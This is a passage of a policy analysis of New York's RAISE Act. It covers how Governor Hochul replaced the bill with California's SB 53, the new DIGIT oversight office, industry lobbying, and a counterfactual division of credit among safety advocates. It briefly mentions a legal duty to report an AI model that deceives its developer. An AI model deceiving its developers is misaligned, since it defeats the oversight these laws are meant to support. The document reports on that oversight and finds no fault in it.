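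The deadline and the larger fine for repeat violations can be traced to the passed bill with some confidence, but the origin of the new office is less clear. The sponsors' bill had no such office. It sent reports to the attorney general and the state's existing homeland security division, and MultiState found no earlier version that charged developers for the cost of regulating them. Gounardes still pointed to the office when City & State asked about the deal, and the sponsors' press release, from the New York State Senate, listed it first among the law's advantages over California's. Press accounts do not report whether Hochul's redline already contained an office. She may have proposed it, since the department that houses it answers to her, or the sponsors may have asked for it in return for giving up the release ban.

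The press release also claimed that the law expands access to incident reports, and it does so for governments. California's emergency office and attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities and state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. New York's office may send reports to any other governmental entity, and may consider those risks but does not have to.

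The sentence letting developers argue that someone else was responsible for a harm is one of the few kept from the bill passed in June, almost word for word. Berman and Oberfield wrongly credited Hochul with softening the law by adding it. It favours the companies, and SB 53 has nothing like it.

Bores said the deal proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes called it the strongest law in the country, which was defensible in December 2025 but depends on what one counts. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks from retaliation and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for them. New York's final law copied much of SB 53 but, oddly, does neither. Bores had already removed his own whistleblower clause in June, and nobody replaced it with California's.

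### The office, the portal and the enforcement unit

The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Its first full-time employee is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California. According to Spangler, Hochul announced on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before enforcement began, that Gilman would be deputy director and oversee the start of the law. His compliance background makes him well suited to checking that companies file what the law requires. Judging whether a laboratory's test for biological weapons is any good takes different skills, which DIGIT will have to hire or borrow.

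The portal opened on 10 November. A large developer must use it to file a disclosure statement, renewed every two years, with the addresses of its New York offices and three people the state can contact. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. This will give New York an official list of large investors in private AI companies. SB 53 has no such requirement. DIGIT must publish the list of registered developers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would be on it, though the law names no company.

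A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has registered and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. This is the closest the final law comes to a release ban, but the conditions are administrative. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The fees could easily exceed the fines. If DIGIT cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, twice the maximum penalty for a first violation. The law requires pro rata shares but does not specify what they should be proportional to.

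Attorney General Letitia James announced her own team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, on 17 November. EconoTimes reported that James had chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office's Economic Justice Division, to lead it, and that hiring was under way. The unit will also enforce other AI safety laws and draft policy proposals.

Dividing the work between two agencies creates a weakness that the passed bill did not have. That bill would have sent every incident report directly to the attorney general. Now the reports go to DIGIT, which is required only to "consider" passing them on to the attorney general, who can sue. The two agencies will probably cooperate, since James and Gilman both stood beside Hochul at the September announcement. James's office has also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or illegal AI development,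 Spangler reported, although the portal does not protect them from being fired for using it.

### What the law adds when California already has one

Lapowsky's objection that a New York copy of SB 53 would be "largely redundant" dates from December, before the sponsors recovered anything. Lawyers who have compared the final texts disagree about how far the objection still holds. Morrison Foerster told clients in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two laws require identical safety plans and transparency reports. The law firm Wiley found in its client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that some provisions differ markedly from California's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, also saw differences that could affect how companies comply.

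Morrison Foerster overlooked, or thought unimportant, the words "in detail" and "handles". If New York enforces them, they could have an effect outside the state, because companies will probably publish one plan that meets New York's stricter test instead of writing a vaguer one for California. If nobody enforces them, companies will post in January 2027 what they have posted for California since January 2026, and the firm's advice will have been correct in practice.

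A second enforcer could also matter. Suppose California's attorney general would pursue 40% of serious violations and New York's would independently pursue 40%. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%

That is a large improvement, but it depends on the two states deciding independently whether to sue. If New York sued only when California had already done so, the figure would stay at 40%, and New York would only add a second fine that is trivial for a large developer. The decisions might be independent because the states elect different attorneys general, and some AI companies have more political weight in California, where most of them are based.

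New York's law could also serve as a backup if a future Californian legislature weakened SB 53. It is a weaker safeguard against federal challenges, because a ruling that struck down SB 53's core duties would probably threaten New York's copy of them too. The Trump administration set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Unlike California's law, New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. MultiState thought this could help against a claim that New York was unconstitutionally regulating commerce in other states.

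The shorter deadline helps other states only if New York shares what it learns, which the law permits but does not require. Narayan proposed sharing reports through a platform that financial regulators already use to exchange confidential information, which would need no new legislation. New York is well placed to try this because it put DIGIT inside a financial regulator. Illinois has a frontier law, SB 315, that starts in 2027, so at least three states will soon have reports to compare. If DIGIT shared a warning on the day it arrived, California could learn of an incident well before its own law required a report.

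The strongest reply to the charge of duplication is New York's rulemaking power. California's emergency office may adopt regulations to recognise equivalent federal standards, and its Department of Technology may recommend new definitions, but changing what companies must report would require new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine described New York's rulemaking authority as broad. DIGIT can require additional reports or publications if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. The law's examples include follow-up information after an incident and copies of companies' safety plans.

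DIGIT might restore part of what Hochul removed by requiring companies to report stolen weights or failed controls even when nobody has been hurt, roughly as the passed bill did. A company could object that the legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly and that an agency may not widen the definition. DIGIT could answer that it was creating a separate report under a separate power, and the text gives that answer some support. DIGIT could not restore the release ban this way, because the extra requirements it may impose concern information.

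So the final law goes further than SB 53, but much of the difference is an office's power to add duties, which it still has to use. On the day the law takes effect, a company that already complies with SB 53 will have to register, pay a fee, report incidents sooner and perhaps write a more specific plan. It will not have to change how it decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If the sponsors had accepted the redline unchanged, the law would have lacked even the faster reports and the more specific plans. The people who spoke to City & State expected a veto if the sponsors held out for the release ban, and a veto would have left New York without the new duties or the office that can add to them.

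## Why the governor turned to California's text

In June 2025, Hochul's office would not commit to a position on the RAISE Act when WRVO (2025) asked about it. Six months later, she struck out the whole bill and offered California's SB 53 in its place. Bores had expected some rewriting. He told Tech Brew (2025) in November that talks were continuing and that chapter amendments give a New York governor options besides signing or vetoing a bill as passed. But he had no reason to expect her to replace the entire text with another state's law.

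Participants and reporters have pointed to pressure from the technology industry, a wish for the same rules in both states, and the threat of federal action. Hochul's own explanation was that the bill was too vague.

### Lobbying and donations

The groups that lobbied hardest wanted a veto. Chamber of Progress wrote to Hochul that the bill "lacks a clear policy rationale". Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) found NetChoice and the American Innovators Network still pressing her in mid-November to reject it. Three weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had concentrated their spending on bills like this one.

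Transformer estimated that the Network spent at least $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York. The lobbying contracts and advertising it found add up to over $350,000, though some of the contracts may have paid for the advertising. In one contract, the firm J Strategies agreed to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting residents and organising online petitions. The Network spent almost $60,000 on Google advertisements, which were shown more than 6 million times. Some Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the advertisements and text messages made it sound as if the bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

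The AI Alliance started its own advertisements on 23 November, sixteen days before Hochul's redline. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, put their cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and their possible reach at more than two million people. The Alliance's members include technology companies, New York University and Cornell. Hochul might have listened to universities more readily than to investors because she is a major supporter of Empire AI, housed at the University at Buffalo. But membership does not show that either university opposed the bill, and neither answered Field's questions.

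Money from fundraisers, unlike lobbying money, goes to the governor's campaign, and Hochul was seeking re-election in 2026. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for her. The San Francisco Public Press, citing The New York Times, reported that Hochul had travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels. Neither account gives a total. The only published figure is for an event held by a supporter of the bill, Bores, who co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul at a Manhattan restaurant on 3 October. AI experts and software engineers attended, and it raised nearly $250,000.

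So it is impossible to say which side gave her more. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that Hochul had delayed the bill to collect donations from both. The delay is poor evidence of this, because she routinely leaves contentious bills until December. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions," but any governor's office would say so whether or not it was true.

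The content of Hochul's redline is better evidence of industry influence than the money. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had been urging changes that would bring the bill closer to SB 53, and a Tech:NYC representative had told The New York Times the same. Hochul's proposal did what they asked. Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" while negotiating the amendments, but he was describing pressure on himself, not on Hochul, and he had losses to explain.

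Other parts of the redline are hard to attribute to lobbyists. It lowered the casualty threshold and gave some duties to developers with little revenue, changes that no company is likely to have asked for. Hochul also ignored one technology group's argument, made to WRVO in June, that the state should regulate particular uses of AI, such as health care decisions, rather than the models themselves. These choices make sense if she adopted a whole law at once instead of working through a list of requests.

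The groups that wanted a veto were only partly satisfied. In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network's director thanked Hochul for her amendments but complained that the law still added to a "growing patchwork" for small developers. The complaint is weak because the heaviest duties start at $500 million in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the signed law, according to IAPP, and OpenAI's head of global affairs called the pairing of New York with California "a big step in the right direction".

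Some people close to the talks thought Hochul was afraid. One person who had seen the redline told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Fox News reported that Bores told Rolling Stone he took Leading the Future's campaign against him as "a message to the governor". This is possible, since the group named him as its target about three weeks before the redline. But both are guesses about what Hochul was thinking, one from an anonymous critic of the redline and the other from a candidate the group was attacking.

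### One set of rules for two states

Hochul worried about conflicting state rules before the super PAC singled out Bores. In September she said it was "hard when one state has a set of rules" and another has its own, and added that many companies should be adopting such controls themselves. The Network had been advertising against the bill since the summer, so lobbyists may already have made this argument to her, but she had stated the view publicly before the heaviest pressure began. When she signed the act, she said it created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", Axios reported. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment also saw the final act as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules, because it harmonises with existing ones.

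The sponsors had unintentionally helped make the case for copying California's law. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, they issued a statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), that included the words "Like California's new law, our RAISE Act does a simple, crucial thing". They meant that California had proved such rules workable, but a governor who wanted less conflict in December could reasonably conclude from the similarity that California's text was good enough.

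SB 53 was also convenient. Another Democratic governor had signed it, the companies it covered were preparing to comply, and their lawyers had already fought over its wording. Hochul had 161 bills on her desk the day she sent the redline, and keeping some clauses of the RAISE Act while softening others would have taken her staff longer than pasting in a finished statute. Lapowsky's sources, who disliked the redline, said Tech:NYC had preferred parts of the RAISE Act. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, New York's main technology lobby had not asked for a complete replacement, and convenience explains the replacement better than lobbying does.

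Hochul did not insist on full uniformity. Within ten days she made concessions that moved the act away from California's text, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) described the resulting reporting duties as "significantly stricter" than California's. A governor determined to have identical rules would have refused those terms. Uniformity seems to have been her opening preference and a respectable public argument, but she was willing to trade some of it for a deal.

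Without SB 53, Hochul would have had to write her own compromise or choose between the June text and a veto. In October, people familiar with the process told Transformer that a veto was unlikely, "especially following the passage of SB 53", which implies they had thought it more likely before. As a rough guess, the chance of a veto would have been about one in three with no California law to borrow, and about half that with one.

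### The federal order

President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after Hochul sent her redline, but she could have anticipated it. Dayen reported that an attempt to block state AI rules through the annual defence bill had just failed, and Trump had said that week that he would impose "One Rulebook" by executive order. The order calls for Justice Department lawsuits against states and cuts to their federal broadband funding, according to IAPP.

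Davis Wright Tremaine set out three arguments that federal lawyers might use. The first is that state rules against bias force AI models to give false answers, but the RAISE Act has no such rules. The second is that requiring a company to publish a safety plan compels it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. The third is that New York's unusual standards would dictate how a developer manages its model everywhere, which could burden commerce between states.

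Copying California weakens the complaint that New York's standards are unusual, but not the complaint about compelled speech, because SB 53 also makes companies publish their plans. Hochul kept the publication duties and cut the ban on releasing dangerous models, which restricts conduct more than speech. If she had feared a First Amendment case, she would have cut the duties and might have kept the ban. Federal pressure therefore explains little of what she took out, though it may have made matching another large state more appealing.

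The order probably did more to get the bill signed. After 11 December, a veto would have looked like obedience to Trump, and the sponsors pressed that point with Hochul. Fox News reported that Gounardes wrote on X that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of the companies promoting Trump's "AI safety ban". When Hochul signed the bill eight days after the order, she drew the same contrast, writing on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Berman and Oberfield called the signing an "ostensible act of defiance". Hochul's concessions to the sponsors also came after the order, which may have strengthened their bargaining position, but in an ordinary negotiation the concessions would also have come near the deadline.

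### The reason Hochul gave

In her approval memorandum, Hochul faulted the bill for imposing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of the release ban, and people outside the industry saw the same problem. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's effects on society, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted the word "reasonable".

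The memo also clarifies that a developer reporting an incident may describe the limits of what it knows if an unaffiliated person has modified the model. This matters most to companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download and alter, because they can't see what happens to the copies.

But vagueness cannot explain most of the redline. Hochul changed or deleted four exact figures in the bill: the $10 million fine, the 72-hour deadline, the $100 million spending threshold, and the $5 million in the clause on distilled models. Her replacements for the first two, $1 million and 15 days, were no more specific. She also proposed safety plans that described a developer's general approach, and the sponsors had to bargain to get the words "in detail" into the text. A governor can want precise duties for companies without wanting detailed disclosures from them, but one whose main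 complaint was a lack of specificity would have had little reason to object to those two words.

The timing also counts against the stated reason. In the week of the redline, Hochul's office gave several news outlets a statement about protecting children, families and consumers that did not mention specificity. The complaint may have been sincere all along, but she made it public only after the deal, when she needed to describe a complete rewrite as "certain clarifications".

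The most likely explanation is that industry pressure made Hochul want a weaker bill, or strengthened a preference she already had, and SB 53 gave her a respectable way to get one quickly. Without the paid campaign, she would probably still have asked for something closer to California's law, because Tech:NYC would have asked for it and she disliked conflicting rules. But she would probably have kept more of the June text.

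### The campaign for signature

Supporters of the bill also lobbied Hochul in the autumn. In the legislature, 73 of the 79 letters to members had backed the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. An anti-surveillance group held events, and a New York dance organisation asked its followers to contact the governor. On 12 December the Tech Oversight Project and ParentsTogether sent her the letter from more than 150 New York parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media.

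The letter, in The Tech Oversight Project (2025), asked Hochul to sign the bill as the legislature had passed it. It singled out the release ban as crucial and said the ban would stop, for example, a model that "encourages self-harm in minors". That was a stretch, since the ban applied only to risks of mass-casualty harm or enormous damage. The letter also described the bill as relying on transparency "Like California's newly enacted SB 53", which again made a switch to California's text sound harmless. It does not mention Hochul's redline, although the press had reported it by then. The organisers had probably drafted the letter before they knew about the redline.

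One New Yorker who had spent about twenty hours researching the bill urged others on an online AI safety forum to phone Hochul's office and ask her to keep the parts that went beyond SB 53. The post suggested a script with a blank for the provision the caller cared about most. The writer had left Hochul a recorded message on 9 December, the day she sent the redline, but was unsure whether a handful of calls would matter. Nobody has published a count of the calls.

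The campaign's effect should appear in what the sponsors gained between 9 and 19 December, chiefly the 72-hour deadline, the more detailed safety plans and the larger repeat fine. In their letter, the parents asked for none of these specifically. They asked for the release ban, which Hochul refused, and for reports to the attorney general, which now go to the Department of Financial Services. They also praised the bill because it "does not create a new bureaucracy", but the deal created one.

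No documentary evidence links the public campaign to any particular concession. City & State credited the legislative leaders with strengthening Hochul's proposal, and campaigners do not take part in the leaders' talks with the governor. The letters and calls may have helped indirectly by assuring the leaders that voters would support them if they held out, and by making a veto more embarrassing. Parents who had lost children could embarrass Hochul more than a warning about bioweapons could, because her statements repeatedly mentioned children and families.

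Most of this campaign would still have existed under baseline 1. The Tech Oversight Project, ParentsTogether and the dancers were not mainly trying to prevent catastrophe, so removing Encode and its allies would leave them in place. But it would remove some of the people who asked for the disputed provisions.

### Veto, copy or compromise

On 8 December, the day before the redline, users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, gave the RAISE Act an 80% chance of becoming law, though the market would have counted even a badly weakened version. The remaining 20% was close to Hochul's veto rate in 2025, about 16% of the bills that passed. A veto was therefore a serious possibility, even though the bill had passed easily. In the same weeks Hochul vetoed a health privacy bill that organisations had criticised as unworkable, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New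 York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*. She could also have let the RAISE Act lapse by leaving it unsigned at the end of the year, IAPP reported.

The redline should have changed the forecast, because a governor who sends the legislature a complete replacement text is prepared to sign it. The remaining risk was that the sponsors would reject it. MultiState described her reported position as California's law or a veto. If Bores, Gounardes and the legislative leaders had accepted the redline when it arrived, New York would almost certainly have enacted a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. The chance seems to be about 95%, with the rest allowing for a collapse in the talks or a change of mind after Trump's order.

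Holding out risked losing even that. Suppose the copy was worth K points a year to the sponsors, the eventual compromise was worth C, and a veto was worth nothing. If p is the chance that holding out produced the compromise and not a veto, then holding out was the better bet when

p × C > K, or p > K ÷ C

If the copy was worth 1 point and the compromise 2, the sponsors needed better than even odds of winning the compromise to justify refusing the copy. If the copy was worth only 0.2, as it might be to someone who saw little difference between it and a veto, they needed only a better than 10% chance. Because the redline duplicated California's law, the sponsors would lose little by walking away, which made their refusal more believable. Hochul would have lost more, because she would have had to explain why New York had no law when California did, days after promising to stand up to Washington.

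On 16 December, WRVO (2025) was still describing an exact match with California's law as a step Hochul could take towards the consistent framework that Leading the Future said it wanted. Axios quoted Bores as saying that the successful negotiations happened in the week of the signing, so the stalemate that City & State described ended only in the last few days. Resistance by the sponsors and the leaders is the only cause with a documented connection to the result, and it would still have been possible under baseline 1, which removes the groups but keeps Bores.

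The sponsors could not save the release ban. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that "We could not get them to see our point of view". If the sponsors had refused any deal without the ban, a veto would have been more likely than not. They accepted the compromise and kept to it, although they could have stalled the amendments until the June text, which included the ban, took effect in March 2026. Gounardes's spokesperson, Billy Richling, told the newspaper in January that if lawmakers missed that deadline, they were "not doing our jobs correctly".

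## Whether California's law would have existed to copy

Hochul could borrow the text of SB 53 in December 2025 because Newsom had signed the bill ten weeks earlier. How much credit the safety movement deserves for the California law depends on who wrote it and why.

### Who wrote SB 53

As Revanur noted, California lets outside groups formally sponsor a bill and negotiate over it. A legislator still has to introduce the bill, but the sponsor may supply the idea or a draft, and the legislature's papers name the sponsor. The California Legislature (2025) listed Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the "source" of SB 53. No comparable record exists for the RAISE Act.

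Two of the three sponsors were motivated by AI safety. Revanur founded Encode in 2020 out of concern about biased algorithms in criminal justice, but she told 80,000 Hours that using ChatGPT had turned her attention to the dangers of much more capable systems. The Secure AI Project wants mandatory safety tests before companies release models, according to *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor*, published by Steyer's campaign. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a sympathetic history of the earlier bill, described the third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, as a progressive nonprofit that contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster. New York left CalCompute out, so the safety groups were responsible for a larger share of what it copied than of SB 53 as a whole.

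The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, took up AI safety after people who were already worried about it sought him out. He said in Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025) that staff at AI laboratories and startup founders had asked him to talk about safety, and that SB 1047 grew out of a series of dinners and salons with them. He also said that AI mattered less to his constituents than housing or health care. By the standard applied to Bores, Wiener was safety-motivated when he wrote these bills, but Bores seems to have reached the subject largely by himself. Without the people who approached him, Wiener would probably have spent 2024 on housing and transport.

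Opponents and supporters of SB 1047 agree that its sponsors shaped the text. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile account, claimed that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, drafted the bill "in all but name". Astral Codex Ten credited the co-sponsors with many of its specifics. Neither published a draft, and Wiener says he also sent early versions to people who later opposed the bill, but the two accounts had opposite reasons for crediting the sponsors. Nathan Calvin, one of the centre's lawyers, spoke for its lobbying arm when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By July 2025 he was speaking for Encode in support of SB 53. Calvin, who reportedly also worked on the RAISE Act, had therefore worked for sponsors of both California bills.

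#### The governor's experts

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of expert advisers led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Wiener counted two of the three as opponents of SB 1047. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), endorsed no bill. It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders evaluate models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) called the draft report's principles surprisingly close to the vetoed bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted one large omission, legal liability.

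The resemblance may have arisen because experts outside the safety movement reached the same conclusions from the evidence, which would suggest that California could have arrived at SB 53 without the movement. Alternatively, SB 1047 may have set the options they considered. The second explanation is at least partly right, because Newsom's request followed directly from the veto. The experts also took comments from safety researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, and from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting forecasts of AI catastrophe.

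New York influenced California too. In June 2025, before SB 53 required companies to publish safety plans, Bommasani and colleagues cited the New York and Illinois bills as examples of state bills that would require safety plans and annual audits. Wiener also said that he and his colleagues worked with legislators from New York. The influence on the wording was probably slight. When California Assembly staff compared the two bills that September, they described an outdated version of the RAISE Act that still had the whistleblower clause Bores had removed in June.

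#### What industry changed

Wiener began SB 53 with the two least disputed parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and CalCompute, and the Senate passed that version 37 to 0 in May. In July he added the safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting. The legislature then cut the bill in late August and early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The table shows what became of some of the main ones in New York, along with two changes that San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* traced to the September edits.

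| Provision | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as signed | New York's final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None | None |
| Revenue at which full duties start | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could create a safety risk | Reportable if it causes death or injury | As in California |
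| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Some employees | None |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |

The last change reflected an objection from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, rather than a request from companies. She had asked Wiener at a hearing why the bill set the number at a hundred, which seemed to her like a lot. Hochul's redline copied that change along with industry's cuts. Companies therefore got some of what they had won in Sacramento without having to argue for each item again in Albany.

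It is unclear who asked for which cut. Wiener's spokesman told the newspaper that the governor's office, companies, advocates, safety experts and academics had all taken part, but his staff would not say who made particular edits. The legislature later refused to release the relevant correspondence, according to the San Francisco Public Press. It is also unclear who wanted the revenue threshold, which New York copied. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that it exempted small developers with dangerous models. They quoted Bommasani and colleagues, the California governor's own experts, who had advised against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, warning that these could miss important companies such as DeepSeek.

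Anthropic's role was more visible. It gave technical assistance, spent $200,000 on lobbying and became the first large AI company to endorse the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In a letter to the legislature, the company argued that the bill would formalise what it and its main rivals already did, and would stop competition from eroding those practices. The endorsement made it harder for others to call the rules unworkable. But it came days after the September cuts, so it is better evidence of why Newsom felt able to sign the bill than of who wrote the text.

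California would probably have had no bill without its safety-motivated sponsors. Industry did not ask for a law on catastrophic risk, though it shaped the limits of the text that Hochul borrowed. Without the companies' involvement, the result would probably have been a stronger SB 53 or another veto.

### Did SB 1047 have to fail first?

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that one could argue Encode needed SB 1047 to get SB 53 passed in the form it took. This could mean that SB 1047 had to exist or that it had to fail, and the evidence for these two claims is quite different.

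The argument that California's law depended on SB 1047 is that the earlier bill introduced legislators to the regulation of frontier models and brought together unions, actors and researchers who could support a second one. After the veto, Newsom needed to show that he still meant to act, so he asked for a report. Wiener, whose new bill had already passed one house, waited for the report and added its recommendations to the bill. Newsom would have found it awkward to reject advice he had commissioned. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had recently left the White House, told Transformer he was roughly 75% confident Newsom would sign.

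Several findings would undermine this account:

- Newsom had planned the expert group before SB 1047 reached him. His 2023 executive order on AI shows an earlier interest, but he announced the group with the veto.
- He would have signed a transparency bill in 2024. Ball suggested just after the veto that supporters split SB 1047 into parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. If opponents would have accepted one of those parts a year earlier, the fight was unnecessary. They may, however, have found transparency moderate only because they had just defeated something stronger.
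- Public alarm would have been enough without it. Revanur conceded that new reasoning models, which work through problems step by step, had made Sacramento more anxious by 2025.
- Another state had passed a similar law without California's example. None has. New York's legislature passed its bill with no earlier failure in Albany, but Bores had studied SB 1047 closely.

The third possibility is the hardest to rule out, because the models improved and the coalition grew in the same year. But general alarm about AI would more likely have produced rules on chatbots and jobs. California probably (perhaps 85%) would not have enacted SB 53 in 2025 without SB 1047.

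The claim that SB 1047 had to fail is much weaker. If Newsom had signed it, California would have had a stricter law a year earlier, and Senator Scott Wiener would not have needed SB 53. Hochul would then have had a stricter model to copy, though she might have refused to. The sponsors did not see the veto as a useful step at the time. Calvin said he was disappointed and called the bill urgent in a statement that Wiener's office published. The veto turned out to have a benefit, but the safety movement lost a year, the liability provisions and the duty to be able to shut a model down.

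### Texts a governor could have borrowed instead

Under baseline 3, the chance that California has a frontier law by December 2025 seems to be about 10%. Two of SB 53's three sponsors are gone, Wiener has no one urging him to act, and Newsom has no SB 1047 to veto and so no reason to commission the report. California had other legislators who knew the subject, and SB 53 later drew support from unions and children's groups. But the supporters who remain would have had more pressing bills of their own.

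Baseline 3 also removes Bores, so Hochul would have had no frontier bill to rewrite. Other texts New York could have copied matter if she or another legislator had wanted such a law anyway, or in a mixed case where Bores writes his bill and only California's authors are missing. At least three sets of these documents were available in 2025.

The first was the set of promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies agreed to test models before release, protect unreleased model weights and publicly report what their models could and could not do. A legislature could have written these promises into a one-page statute, though it would have had to decide which companies to bind and what would happen to any that broke them.

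A governor could also have turned to the companies' own safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. She could have required each large developer to publish its framework and follow it, which is the core of SB 53. That would have been easier than writing one company's framework into law for its rivals. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said SB 53 codified voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

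The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was the most detailed of these texts. It requires signatories to write safety frameworks and reports on their models, but not to publish them in full. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that signed the code, or that made a safety agreement with a federal agency, as complying with California's rules. Hochul could have adopted the same rule in New York. It would have been easy to draft and popular with most of the companies, but would have added almost nothing to what Europe already required. It would at least have put pressure on Meta, which had not signed the code.

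The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* offered a fourth option, a bill on catastrophic risk called the Responsible AI Act of 2025. The Center is a safety group and wrote the bill to be copied, so it would not exist under baseline 3.

New York could therefore have found most of the wording for a transparency law without SB 53. It would probably have missed the less obvious clauses, especially the duty to report a model that deceives its developer, which Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, called the first of its kind in the world. It would also have had no finished statute to copy.

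#### Where to stop

People motivated by safety also influenced these substitutes, but to different degrees. They had the least influence on the White House promises, because the administration was also concerned with discrimination, privacy and fraud. Bruce Reed, who led its work on AI, later joined Common Sense Media, the children's group, and praised SB 53 while there. They had the most influence on the company frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, drawing on ideas from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Their influence on the European code was in between. Officials commissioned the code to carry out a broad AI law, but Bengio chaired one of the groups that wrote its safety chapter.

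One could also remove these authors, then the researchers who influenced them. But several hundred experts, including the heads of major AI companies, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Without anyone who shared that worry, some of the companies the RAISE Act regulates would not exist. Nobody can say what New York would have done about an industry that had developed so differently.

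A sensible place to stop is a choice that someone could have made. In early 2024, donors and campaigners could decide whether to work on state bills, but they could not undo promises that companies had made the year before. Baseline 3 therefore removes the people who drafted the state bills and leaves the companies, Washington and Brussels as they were. The movement's longer influence on the industry belongs in an account of how companies came to write safety plans. Counting it as part of a campaign in Albany would exaggerate what that campaign achieved.

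### Dividing the credit

Many people have claimed credit for these laws. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) named the group, Wiener and the other two sponsors as leaders of the campaign. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025), Kleinman celebrated the signing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which called it a landmark for the safety movement. In January 2026 Newsom boasted that New York had adopted California's approach. Bores and Gounardes could reply that without their bill, New York would have had no legislation in which to adopt it.

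Each claim can be true when taken alone. Suppose New York's law is worth 10 points. Without the New York sponsors and campaigners, the state might still have copied California at some point, a possibility worth 1 point. Without California's authors, New York might have passed something of its own but faced a higher risk of a veto, which makes that history worth 6. With neither, it would have had nothing. Removing each group in turn gives:

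New York's contribution = 10 − 1 = 9

California's contribution = 10 − 6 = 4

The two groups' figures add up to 13 points for a law worth 10, because each group correctly counts the 3 points that exist only because both were present. Anyone who adds the figures together, such as a donor who supported both campaigns, mistakenly counts those 3 points twice.

One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of arrival. New York adds 6 if it arrives first and 9 if it arrives second. California adds 1 if first and 4 if second.

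New York's share = (6 + 9) ÷ 2 = 7.5

California's share = (1 + 4) ÷ 2 = 2.5

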